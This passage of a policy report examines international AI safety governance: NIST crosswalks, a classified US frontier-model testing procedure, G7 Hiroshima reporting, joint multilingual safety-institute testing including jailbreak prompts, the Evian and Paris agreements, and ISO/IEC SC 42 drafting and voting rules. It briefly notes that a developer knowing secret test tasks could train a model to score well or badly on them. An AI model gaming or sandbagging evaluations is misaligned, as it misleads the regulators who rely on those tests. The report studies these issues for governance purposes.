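By itself, a crosswalk shows only that two frameworks use similar wording. It can support a claim that their requirements are equivalent if the units compared are small, the comments record the differences, and somebody has checked each framework for requirements missing from the other. None of the crosswalks in the table above meets all three conditions. A crosswalk also cannot create legal acceptance, because both frameworks are voluntary and the people who compile it have no power to bind a regulator. Some US state laws cite the NIST framework, and a company might use a crosswalk to argue that it had followed something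 equivalent, but the regulator or a court would decide whether to accept that argument.

Crosswalks are still useful. A company that has completed AI Verify can see which American recommendations it has probably covered already and concentrate on the rest. Officials learn where their texts differ before they start negotiating. A crosswalk also takes little effort, because neither government has to change its own framework.

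That also means the differences remain, and they are hard to manage once many countries take part. Two foreign provisions that each partly match the same NIST provision may not match each other, so the NIST framework is not a reliable hub for comparing them. For example, the Japanese items on decommissioning and Singapore's Accountability 9.4.1 are both matched to Govern 1.7, but they could cover different parts of it and have nothing in common. Comparing *n* frameworks directly takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 crosswalks, so ten countries would need 45. If all ten compared their texts with one international standard, they would need ten.

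Crosswalks also go out of date when either side changes. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has since published a later version of the guidelines, which refers to a law of June 2025. The 2024 crosswalk therefore compares a superseded Japanese text with an American one that NIST is rewriting. On 29 September 2026 President Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" and "AI" with "SI". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name* that the order leaves legal definitions unchanged for now but creates a terminology problem for people who run AI governance programmes. NIST (2026) already used the new term in a November draft on attacks against "SI systems", and a foreign official has to know that older documents call these AI systems.

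### The American testing framework that partners cannot read

For frontier models, the most relevant American text is not the NIST framework. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary procedure for testing models before release. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how it is meant to work:

1. A small group of national security officials builds classified benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities, such as a model's ability to break into computer systems.
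2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models reach a classified threshold and so count as "covered frontier models".
3. The government asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before they first release them to "trusted partners".
4. The trusted partners, which include critical infrastructure firms, get early access to the models.

The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Reaching the threshold therefore triggers a request for access and does not mean the model has failed a test. The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so they do not measure whether a model can help with biological weapons.

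Just before the framework was due, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, wrote that it was still unclear how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model, and whether the process was truly voluntary. The White House met its 1 August deadline but did not publicly answer any of these questions. In CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, an official confirmed that the text was final and that the White House would discuss it with industry the next day, but gave no details of its contents. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News found nothing published by 10 September, and there is no sign of a release by early December.

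Secrecy prevents anyone from starting a crosswalk, because choosing a unit of comparison requires a list of elements. It also prevents full adoption. A partner government could copy the 30-day window, which is public, but could not tell its own developers which models the window applies to. The results are also hard for a foreign regulator to use, because if the NSA decides that a model is not covered, the regulator cannot tell whether the model is weak or the threshold is high. NIST lists a crosswalk only if the other text is freely available online. It has been lenient about ISO standards, which cost money but which anyone can buy.

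There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train its model to do well or badly on them, and a list of the capabilities that worry the NSA would interest attackers. The US government could show the text to close allies in confidence. That might be enough for a few intelligence partners, but not for SC 42, where company experts draft the standards and China has a vote.

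The White House could probably publish much of the framework without revealing the tests, as exam boards publish a syllabus but keep the questions secret. It could release the definition of a covered model, the form of the test report and the rules for choosing assessors. The Federation of American Scientists makes a narrower proposal. It objects that the NSA both sets and applies the standard, with no outside check for mistakes, and suggests that federally funded research centres independently assess the evaluation standards. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. Partners would then have some public American text to compare with their own, but still no threshold. For now, the closest text available to them is NIST's draft guidance on measuring uplift, and no public document requires the NSA to follow it.

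## Agreements among allied governments

Allied governments have tried to spread AI safety practices by signing shared texts, asking companies to report publicly on how they follow those texts, and testing the same models together in their own laboratories. The United States assumed in its 2023 plan that it would lead this work, but in 2026 some of its closest allies signed new texts without it.

### The Hiroshima code and the reports companies file

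The Group of Seven (G7) consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union takes part in its meetings. In May 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process. *The Gender Code* (2025) describes the twelve guiding principles and the code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI that resulted from this process. G7 leaders published the code on 30 October 2023, the same day President Biden signed Executive Order 14110.

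The code resembles the promises that companies had made to the White House that summer. It asks developers to find and reduce risks before and after release, partly through outside testing, and counts help with chemical and biological weapons among those risks. It also asks them to help develop international technical standards and to adopt them where appropriate, but it sets no tests or thresholds. The duties fall on companies, which are free to ignore them. The governments therefore gave up very little by agreeing, which may be why they needed only five months to do so.

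The G7 asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, to find a way to monitor who follows the Hiroshima AI code of conduct. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes the result, a standard questionnaire that organisations have been able to fill in since February 2025. The questionnaire covers risk identification, information security, transparency, governance, content authentication, safety research and the advancement of human and global interests, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

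By the end of November 2026, the OECD had published 60 reports from about 44 organisations. Of these reports, 25 came from the first round and the other 35 use a revised questionnaire. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI reported both times. Meta and xAI have never reported, nor has any Chinese company. Many of the reporting organisations are far from the frontier of AI development, including the Paris transport operator RATP and a South Korean preparatory school.

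When the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire on 28 May, it named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete it and encouraged them to do so by 1 September, in time for its next review. By the end of November, only about 20 of them had a report on the site. Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank were among those without one, although Amazon and SoftBank had reported in the first round. Anthropic was not on the list but submitted a report.

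*How are AI developers managing risks?* (OECD, 2025) examines the first 20 of the 25 reports in the first round. According to its summary, many organisations are developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risks, including adversarial testing and AI tools that help explain a model's behaviour. This finding is based on the companies' own reports, which the OECD does not check before publishing. The OECD also warns that a listing does not certify that a company complies with the code.

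*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies say they reduce AI risks, cites other reviewers who found the first reports high-level, inconsistent in scope and hard to compare or verify. Version 2.0 is better organised, with separate questions for those who build models, those who build applications and those who use them. But it still has no questions about which risks an organisation faces or which safeguard addresses which risk. A developer could truthfully report that it red-teams its models without mentioning biological weapons, the number of novices in its trial or the result that would have stopped the release.

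*Unmitigated?* proposes that companies report against a fixed list of controls, such as the 72 subcategories of the NIST framework, and match each control to a risk. That would make gaps easier to see, but many of the subcategories are too loosely worded for it to be enough by itself. The version 2.0 changes were aimed mainly at small and medium-sized firms. Making the form easier for them is reasonable, but it does little to reveal more about the few developers whose models could cause a catastrophe.

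### Testing the same models together

Joint testing is meant to supply evidence that does not come from the developer, which the reports lack. In November 2024 the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at a meeting in San Francisco. According to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), the first members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, which became chair. They chose to work on the risks of synthetic content, the testing of foundation models, and risk assessment for advanced systems. Members and other funders committed over $11 million for research. In December 2025 the group dropped "safety" from its name, as the American institute had a few months earlier, and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,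 Evaluation and Science.

Two competent laboratories in different countries can test the same model and get very different results. Suppose a model completes a hacking task on 20% of its attempts. A laboratory that allows one attempt will record a success rate of about 20%. A laboratory that allows five independent attempts, and counts the task as solved if any succeeds, will record about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). If a standard said only that a model must score below 50%, the model would pass in one country and fail in the other. The institutes used their early exercises mostly to find choices like this one.

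| Exercise | Models | What the institutes tested |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, invented answers to questions about a given text, and performance in several languages |
| February 2025 | Two open-weight models | Safeguards against five kinds of harm, in ten languages |
| Mid-2025 | Open and closed models working as agents | Leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks |

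The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise as a pilot, more to learn how to work together than to judge the model. Singapore led the second. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts into languages including French, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu, and gave them to both models. The prompts tested how the models handled privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Another AI model and human reviewers then graded the answers.

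The safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and the differences depended on the kind of harm. The institutes also compared the AI grader with the human reviewers and found that its reliability varied. For a standards committee, these findings mean that testing a model only in English does not show that it is safe in other languages, and that developers who use an AI grader need to check it in every language it grades.

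In the third exercise, Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. The institutes again concentrated on problems of method and deliberately said less about how capable or safe the agents were. They did not issue a joint verdict on any particular frontier model.

None of the three exercises measured whether a model helps novices make biological weapons. Ten governments would find it hard to share the material for such a test safely, and some of them have little expertise in the field. The write-ups of the second and third exercises do not list the United States as a participant, although it chaired the network at its launch. The results do not bind any regulator.

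Some institutes also work in pairs. In November 2026 Britain and Norway agreed to share good practice on testing and evaluation between their institutes, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which creates no legal obligations.

In May 2026 the G7's digital ministers tried to bring reporting and testing closer together. They endorsed the revised questionnaire and promised discussions on making risk assessment frameworks easier to compare, which would include members of the institutes' network and the OECD. If the institutes agreed how to run and describe a test, the OECD could ask companies to report results in that form, which could in time give the questionnaire a technical basis.

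### Two suspended models and the Evian summit

Two weeks later, on 12 June 2026, the US government took a very different approach, directing Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Newsday (2026) reported that the company took both offline to comply but did not think the government's security concern justified the order. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, that concern was a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic disabled the models worldwide, so American customers lost access too.

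Accounts differ on the measure's legal form. The Next Web describes export controls, while *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) describes an executive order. Either way, allies had no part in the decision. Anthropic shut the models down without advance notice (Bitter, 2026, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*). Any European hospitals or banks that had built services on Fable 5 would have lost them because of a foreign government's judgement about a risk that their own regulators had not assessed.

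The G7 leaders met at Evian, France, three days later. On 17 June they had a working lunch with about a dozen technology executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. President Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials now accepted that frontier models could be dangerous, but he called their response "strictly nationalist". He warned that American AI firms might lose value if customers could be cut off so suddenly, and said France would put more money into its own industry in case cooperation failed.

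Other European leaders were milder. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted Europe to work with Washington to keep AI's benefits available to all countries, according to DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026). Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly. She also argued that the EU's use of the best models was in both sides' interest, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

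Much of the discussion at Evian was therefore about access to advanced American models. The leaders considered a "trusted partners" scheme that would let approved countries or companies outside the United States use these models, especially to strengthen their cyber defences. Executive Order 14409 uses the same phrase for organisations that get a model before its general release, whereas the leaders were discussing whether allies could have the model at all.

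Among the executives, Altman asked for an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing" and provide impartial analysis of risks. People who described the lunch to CNBC anonymously said Amodei and Hassabis preferred a US-led coalition. Amodei's version would include structured access to frontier models and trade in chips that excluded China. Altman's forum could admit any country that accepted its methods, while membership in the coalition would depend on which countries the US government trusted.

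Bitter quotes the leaders' commitment to share data and impartial evaluations and to develop "common standards in assessments methodologies" for AI models. The leaders also asked the G7's cyber experts to share more information about frontier models, and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study the effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs. They did not reach a joint declaration on access. Macron announced that several democratic powers, which he did not name, would start building a cooperation platform in the coming months to set common AI standards, including for cybersecurity.

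Anthropic's talks with the US Commerce Department were still under way when the summit opened. Macron expected progress within weeks on wider access to American models, but in mid-July Bitter still described the trusted-partner programme as a reported initiative. By November Anthropic had released a successor, Fable 5.2, for general use. This gave allies a usable model again, but nothing agreed at Evian prevents Washington from issuing another such order.

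### The September statement and the Paris Declaration

The next initiative came from smaller powers. On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland, joined by the leaders of 18 other countries and von der Leyen, published a one-page statement (full text in President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The number of countries rose to 21 by the next day and 26 by 25 September, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya, Kazakhstan and South Africa, so the group was already much wider than the G7.

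They wanted three things:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by qualified outsiders who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
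3. UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when models cross capability thresholds.

The demand for "mandatory" testing is weaker than it sounds, because it is addressed to companies and no government promised to pass a law requiring the tests. A company could read it as a request to make testing compulsory under its own rules, which several developers would say they have already done. The third demand is more ambitious, because verification and thresholds would require detail that the voluntary commitments lack, but the signatories only asked UN members to explore it.

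The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). So the governments with direct authority over most leading developers were absent. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, which includes China and India.

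France then hosted a meeting on 9 November, at the Élysée Palace and by video link, where governments and companies agreed on the Paris Declaration, also known as the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The declaration may be the first product of the platform that Macron had announced at Evian, though it mentions the Evian meeting only as one of several foundations, alongside the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments.

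The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives nine governments and nine companies:

- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Cohere from Canada, Black Forest Labs from Germany, Synthesia from Britain, Domyn from Italy, and Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models.

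The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gave an earlier list, with only six of those governments and a tenth company, Sakana AI of Japan. It also named four civil society groups and said the declaration was open to new endorsements. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but that the US government, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

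The central promise is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would build on existing frameworks and use common technical standards, evaluation tools and methods that keep up with the models. The declaration singles out cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and loss of control over a model. The institutes' network would help make methods and results easier to compare. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository that could hold red-teaming protocols and test results.

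For the novice trial, that could mean a shared protocol and a shared format for the results, with the dangerous details removed. This would be real progress on how trials are run and recorded, two things that company promises leave vague. The declaration doesn't specify how much the model may improve novices' success, or who decides. It has no deadlines or penalties, and it names nobody to write the framework. The French AI safety group CeSIA told The Next Web that the declaration lacked teeth.

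The developers' own promises vary in strength. They commit to disclosing capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to supporting independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, which gives a reluctant company wide discretion. Their promise to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control is firmer. It applies during training and internal use as well as after release, and an assessor could at least ask to see the mechanisms demonstrated.

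All the signatories also promised to ensure strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. This comes closest to connecting a promise to a binding rule, but the promise is only as demanding as the standards themselves, and it has no content where a company's national authority has neither set nor recognised any.

The absence of the US government matters less than it might, because three large American developers signed the Paris text themselves. Their commitments are still voluntary, however, and the leading American companies did not all sign the same document. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord in September but not the Paris text, Microsoft signed only the Paris text, and Anthropic and OpenAI signed both. An auditor comparing these companies would have to start from two documents with different requirements.

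### Whether allies follow an American lead

There is some evidence that allies still accept American leadership. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney reportedly agreed at Evian that the United States could lead a coalition on AI. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said other leaders in the room acknowledged that the United States could play the main role in setting standards, though OpenAI has an interest in that outcome.

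Allies have also followed the United States on supply chains. Fourteen countries have joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology and economic security, according to ArcticToday's *Norway joins the Pax Silica initiative*. In November the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*.

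On safety rules, however, several allied governments acted without the United States in 2026. Canada accepted the idea of American leadership in June, then signed both of the autumn texts, which the United States did not sign. Norway joined Pax Silica and initiated the September statement. Japan, a close ally with strong reasons to avoid a quarrel, signed in Paris. These governments do not seem to be turning against Washington, as they cooperate with it on chips and security while working with one another on testing.

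One explanation is that the United States controls assets its partners want, such as advanced models and chips, so they have a strong reason to join groups that offer access. A safety standard offers no such reward unless Washington makes access depend on it. The other explanation is that the White House has not published an American framework for allies to follow, and the accord signed in September was only with companies, so countries that wanted a common text had to write one.

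The June order may also have weakened the appeal of American leadership. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a think tank in Brussels, said it showed that countries could be "in an extremely vulnerable position" if they lost access. A government that fears another cut-off has reason to favour standards its own laboratories can apply and to support domestic developers. Bitter lists several programmes that G7 members have started in order to depend less on the United States, and thinks they intend to pursue both independence and cooperation.

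Allies still need the United States, because most frontier developers are American and the US government has shown that it can take a model off the market within a day. The United States will also hold the G7 presidency in 2027, and could use the year to make the Evian wording on assessment methods specific or let the Hiroshima process drift. Allies will probably follow an American proposal if it is public and offers them something, and go ahead in smaller groups if there is no such proposal.

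### Starting with a small group

The G7's seven governments have similar institutions, so they can agree on a text faster than the whole UN membership. As close allies, they can also share sensitive test material that they would never show a large committee. Kirton argues that companies and governments both need a coordinated G7 approach, because companies would otherwise face eight sets of national rules on what they can offer. He adds that American companies need information from trusted partners to keep US systems secure.

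Kirton also reports that G7 members complied with 74% of the AI and quantum commitments from the summits of 2018 and 2025, and the United States with 76%. He puts average compliance with the digital commitments made in Canada in June 2025 at 91%, and American compliance at 84%. These rates are high for diplomatic promises, but they measure what governments did, not companies, and a government can easily comply with a promise to encourage or discuss something. According to The Next Web, the G7 has produced principles and codes but no enforceable regulation. Brookings, an American think tank, has called for enforceable G7 standards.

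A small group can also find problems with a method before it becomes part of a standard, as the institutes did with AI graders when they ran tests in ten languages. Ten members were enough for this, and Kenya, Singapore and South Korea added languages that the G7 alone would have missed.

Most objections concern who is left out. Bitter observes that the G7 has become the main forum for its members and the most powerful AI companies but excludes China, which leaves its claim to universal legitimacy unresolved. Chinese developers have no obligations under G7 texts and little reason to follow them voluntarily, and talks between the United States and China take place separately from the G7. If the group's rules are burdensome, developers outside it gain an advantage. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma that Cihon describes, but among countries instead of companies.

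The exclusion would cause trouble again at the next stage, in SC 42, where the G7 countries have seven votes and China has one. Delegates from elsewhere might resent being asked to approve a finished text from a group of rich countries. NIST's consultation had already found low- and middle-income countries poorly represented in standards work, and the September signatories asked for expertise and trusted evaluation in all regions. The Hiroshima process has a Friends Group for countries outside the G7, but joining it does not amount to helping write the code.

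A small group of governments seems best suited to developing test methods and reporting formats, since outsiders can check these and improve them later without having accepted any limit on their own companies. It is poorly suited to setting thresholds for everyone, because how much extra danger to tolerate is a political choice, and countries that had no say in it have good reason to reject it. Which governments belong also matters more than how many. Nine governments that include neither the United States nor China can agree on how to test a frontier model, but they depend on developers' goodwill for access to most of the models.

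## How an international standard is written

The governments and companies behind the Paris Declaration promised to use common technical standards for evaluating frontier models. Experts still have to write some of those standards, including a shared method for testing whether a model gives novices dangerous help. The main candidate to write them is SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC. Its procedure changed in autumn 2026. ISO (2026) told its members in May that one rulebook for both organisations would take effect on 5 October, with a single time limit for all projects and a new way to adopt texts from outside.

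### From proposal to publication

Most standards go through the six stages that ISO/IEC (2026) set out in the new rulebook:

| Stage | Document | Who acts | Usual time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | The committee's participating members vote | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
| Preparatory | Working draft | Experts in a working group write the text | None for this stage alone |
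| Committee | Committee draft | The committee's members comment | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
| Enquiry | Draft international standard | All national bodies vote | 12 weeks |
| Approval | Final draft international standard | All national bodies vote | 6 weeks |
| Publication | International standard | The central offices correct and publish the text | 6 weeks |

Participating members are countries that commit to voting and contributing to a committee's work, while observing members mainly follow it. SC 42 had 39 participating and 26 observing members in August 2024, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024).

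Suppose Britain's national standards body wants a standard for the novice trial for biological weapons. It submits a proposal, preferably with a first draft. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve, and at least five of those in favour must also nominate experts to do the work. Few countries have people who understand both biological weapons and AI testing, so finding five such countries could be harder than winning the vote. If very few countries have the knowledge, the committee can ask the board that oversees technical work to accept fewer than five.

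The experts then write a working draft, and are supposed to leave national interests aside. Once the experts agree, the national bodies comment on a committee draft, and the committee has to respond to every comment. The chair judges when there is consensus, which means general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from an important part of those concerned. Nobody has a veto, so if a large developer objected to having an outside assessor, the chair would have to try to settle the dispute but could then record the objection and move on. The chair can skip the committee draft stage when the experts already agree.

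The draft international standard is the first text on which every national body can vote, including those outside the committee. If it passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. (CEN and CENELEC plan a similar shortcut for six delayed European AI standards.) Otherwise the experts revise it, usually into a final draft that the national bodies can accept or reject but not alter.

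A project has 36 months from joining the committee's programme to reach the approval stage. ISO and IEC automatically cancel projects that miss this limit, although a committee can get one extension of up to 12 months. A project that uses the full 36 months takes about three and a half years including the votes before and after, or four and a half with the extension. A committee can also spend up to 24 months studying an immature subject before anyone proposes a standard.

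Time that laboratories spend comparing test results does not count towards the limit. The safety institutes could therefore try out and correct a draft method for the novice trial without endangering the project, although this would delay the standard.

### The vote on a draft

A draft international standard passes if it meets two conditions:

1. At least two-thirds of the votes that participating members cast are in favour.
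2. No more than a quarter of all votes, including those from outside the committee, are against.

ISO requires participating members to vote on drafts from their own committee, but they may abstain. The tally excludes abstentions and negative votes submitted without technical comments.

Suppose 40 participating members respond to the draft on the novice trial, and nobody else votes. Of these, 24 vote in favour, 10 vote against, each with technical comments, and 6 abstain. Abstentions aren't counted, so 34 votes remain. The 24 votes in favour are 71% of these, which meets the two-thirds condition. But the 10 votes against are 29%, more than the quarter allowed, so the draft fails.

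The draft would have passed if the six countries that abstained had voted in favour, because the opponents would then have made up exactly a quarter of 40 votes. Six favourable votes from countries outside the committee would have had the same effect, so a sponsor has good reason to canvass countries that took no part in the drafting.

When only participating members vote, the one-quarter condition is always stricter, because it requires 75% in favour. The two-thirds condition matters when many outsiders vote, since it stops them from passing a text that too many of the committee's own members oppose.

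With 34 votes cast, blocking a draft takes nine votes against, so the seven G7 countries would need two allies and China would need eight.

The rule about technical comments suits test methods better than thresholds. A country can easily explain in technical terms why it thinks the trial has too few participants. But the view that 15 percentage points of extra success is too dangerous is a political judgement, and a country that holds it may also need a technical argument to make sure its vote counts.

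After a failed vote, the chair can put a revised draft to another vote, lasting eight weeks, send it back to the committee for comments, or offer it as a technical specification, which has less authority than a standard. The committee can also cancel the project.

### What SC 42's main standards require

SC 42's best-known standards cover vocabulary, risk management, management systems and impact assessment.

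ISO/IEC 22989, from 2022, defines AI terms and includes a scale of automation. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses the fifth level of this scale to explain what it means by full autonomy. The main benefit of a vocabulary standard is that people in different countries can be sure they are discussing the same thing. But ISO/IEC 22989 has no test for deciding which level a system has reached, so two laboratories could accept its definitions and still classify the same system differently.

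ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, gives guidance on managing AI risks. It applies ISO's general approach to risk management, in which an organisation identifies its risks, analyses them, decides which ones need action, acts on those, and keeps checking. The organisation chooses its own criteria for an acceptable risk. Because the document makes recommendations, not requirements, an assessor cannot pass or fail an organisation against it.

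ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, does set requirements. *AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce, calls it the cornerstone of international AI standards. An organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and impacts of its systems, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists controls, for example on data and on informing users, and the organisation must justify leaving any of them out. Independent auditors can certify that an organisation meets the standard. However, the standard does not set a maximum level of risk or specify tests that a model must pass.

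ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect people. It covers when to assess a system and what to record about its intended uses, foreseeable misuse, and possible benefits and harms. A frontier developer that followed it carefully would probably consider in writing whether someone could use its model to make a weapon. The developer would still decide how serious the danger must be before it holds the model back.

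### Process standards and outcome standards

The last three documents are process standards, which govern what an organisation does. An outcome standard would set a requirement for the model itself, such as a limit on how much it increases novices' success.

Suppose two developers run the novice trial, and neither can rule out that its model raises the success rate by 19 percentage points. One has a limit of 15 points and holds its model back, while the other has a limit of 25 and releases a model that might give substantial help with a weapon. Both identified the risk, measured it, compared the result with a written criterion and had a senior manager approve the decision, so both could hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001.

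For most products, experience makes up for a weakness like this. A factory with a quality management system gets complaints about faulty parts, traces the cause and changes how it works. Management system standards rely on this learning. An AI developer can learn the same way from wrong answers or small data leaks, which are common and do limited damage. But it has to prevent even the first biological attack that its model could make possible. For that it has to rely on tests before release, and ISO/IEC 42001 does not specify how good those tests must be.

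ISO/IEC 42001 also has to suit any organisation that develops or uses AI. Requirements that are reasonable for a bank with a chatbot are unlikely to cover the few dangers that only a frontier developer creates.

Process standards are useful because they make it harder to forget a test or to release a model without anyone taking responsibility, and they remain useful when the technology changes. But a government can't limit dangerous capabilities by adopting a process standard such as ISO/IEC 42001. It needs a standard that sets out how to measure the capability and what the pass mark is. Such a standard would fit the ISO/IEC rulebook, under which requirements should specify performance rather than design wherever possible.

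### SC 42's work on evaluation and agents

SC 42 is working on measurement, mostly for ordinary uses of AI. Three of its projects appear in the list of documents that Nannini and colleagues studied:

- **ISO/IEC 4213, second edition:** measuring performance at classification, regression, clustering and recommendation.
- **ISO/IEC 23282:** evaluating systems that process human language.
- **ISO/IEC 24970:** logging what an AI system does.

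A notice from ISO (2025) adds a preliminary project on building and maintaining collections of text for language systems.

The work on classification could help two laboratories use the same method to calculate the error rate of a system that screens X-rays, but it would not help them measure how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon. The work on language evaluation is more relevant to frontier models, but a good translation score doesn't show whether a model can plan a cyberattack. Logging matters most for agents, which carry out long series of actions with little supervision, because investigators need a record to find the step that went wrong.

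The two red-teaming documents that NIST staff were contributing to in March 2026 are probably the closest match to pre-release testing. An agreed red-teaming procedure would make results easier to compare, but it need not define which results are acceptable. None of these projects appears to limit a frontier model's capabilities. However, SC 42 had 35 projects under development in August 2024, so others may come closer.

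Agents are a difficult subject for standards writers. Nannini and colleagues note that neither the EU's AI Act nor the draft European standards for it treat "agent" as a formal category. They also cite The Future Society, a think tank, which concluded that the standards would probably not fully address the risks from agents. Part of the problem is that security researchers published detailed classifications of attacks on agents only after the European committee had drafted its AI cybersecurity standard, so the January 2026 working documents did not reflect them.

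### Drafting time and model releases

Anthropic took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 and had a successor in general use by November. A developer that released a new model every five months would release about seven during a 36-month project. If SC 42 had accepted a project based on the safety institutes' first joint exercise in November 2024, that project would have until November 2027 to reach the approval stage.

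ISO's earlier planning rules let a committee choose a track of 18, 24 or 36 months. The new rulebook removes the shorter tracks. Committees can still finish early, but they no longer have to commit to an earlier deadline.

Published standards can also go unchanged for a long time. Under maintenance rules that apply from May 2027, a first edition can go up to five years before the committee must review it, and each confirmation can add up to 12 more years. The committee may start a revision at any time, but the new text must go through drafting and voting again. An amendment opens only part of the text to comments, which should reduce disputes, though not necessarily the number of votes. The ICC paper argues that standards can still be more responsive than regulation, but says that standards bodies often start new projects when a minor update would do.

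The damage from delay depends on what is in the standard. The headings of a test report will probably still make sense when the next model comes out, but test tasks go out of date much faster. Under the rulebook, a committee can ask for a maintenance agency or maintain the standard as a database if the material needs frequent changes. An agency that maintained test tasks for dangerous capabilities would also have to keep them secret, which is hard when drafts are circulated to every national body.

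### Faster routes through ISO and IEC

ISO and IEC also publish documents that need less agreement, and they can adopt texts that other organisations have finished. The times below cover voting and formal comments, not drafting.

| Route | Agreement needed to publish | Usual time | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full international standard | Both voting conditions | 38 weeks | Long drafting period |
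| Technical specification | Two-thirds of participating members voting | 20 weeks | Rival specifications can coexist |
| Publicly available specification | Simple majority of participating members voting | 8 weeks, plus any decision to start | Lasts six years at most |
| Adoption of an outside text | Both voting conditions | 24 weeks for a new submitter's first text | Almost no chance to change the text |

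A *technical specification* is for a subject that is still developing, which fairly describes frontier testing. It can contain requirements, so an assessor could use it. The draft on the novice trial failed with 24 votes for and 10 against, but it would pass as a technical specification because only the two-thirds condition applies.

A *publicly available specification* is meant to meet an urgent market need, and the same draft would need only 18 of the 34 votes. ISO's *New work items* (2026) lists two that the road vehicles committee has proposed on AI safety, one for definitions and one for general requirements. A committee can also publish an outside organisation's existing document this way, and the committee's chair can start the vote. If NIST finished its guidance on measuring uplift and allowed ISO and IEC to use it, SC 42 could in principle publish it after one eight-week vote.

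The faster process produces weaker agreement. If a specification passed by 18 votes to 16, the 16 countries that voted against it would have little reason to use it. The rules also allow competing specifications, so one group of countries could support an American test method and another a Chinese one. A developer could then choose whichever method made its model look safer, and the results would no longer be comparable.

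The *adoption process* replaced the old fast-track procedure in October 2026. An organisation first applies to the committee for recognition, which requires a two-thirds majority in an eight-week vote. It can then submit a finished text with an explanatory report. The committee votes for four weeks on whether to proceed, again requiring a two-thirds majority. If it approves, all national bodies vote for 12 weeks under the normal rule. If their comments show that the text needs immediate technical changes, the process ends, unless the submitter agreed at the start to move the text to the ordinary route.

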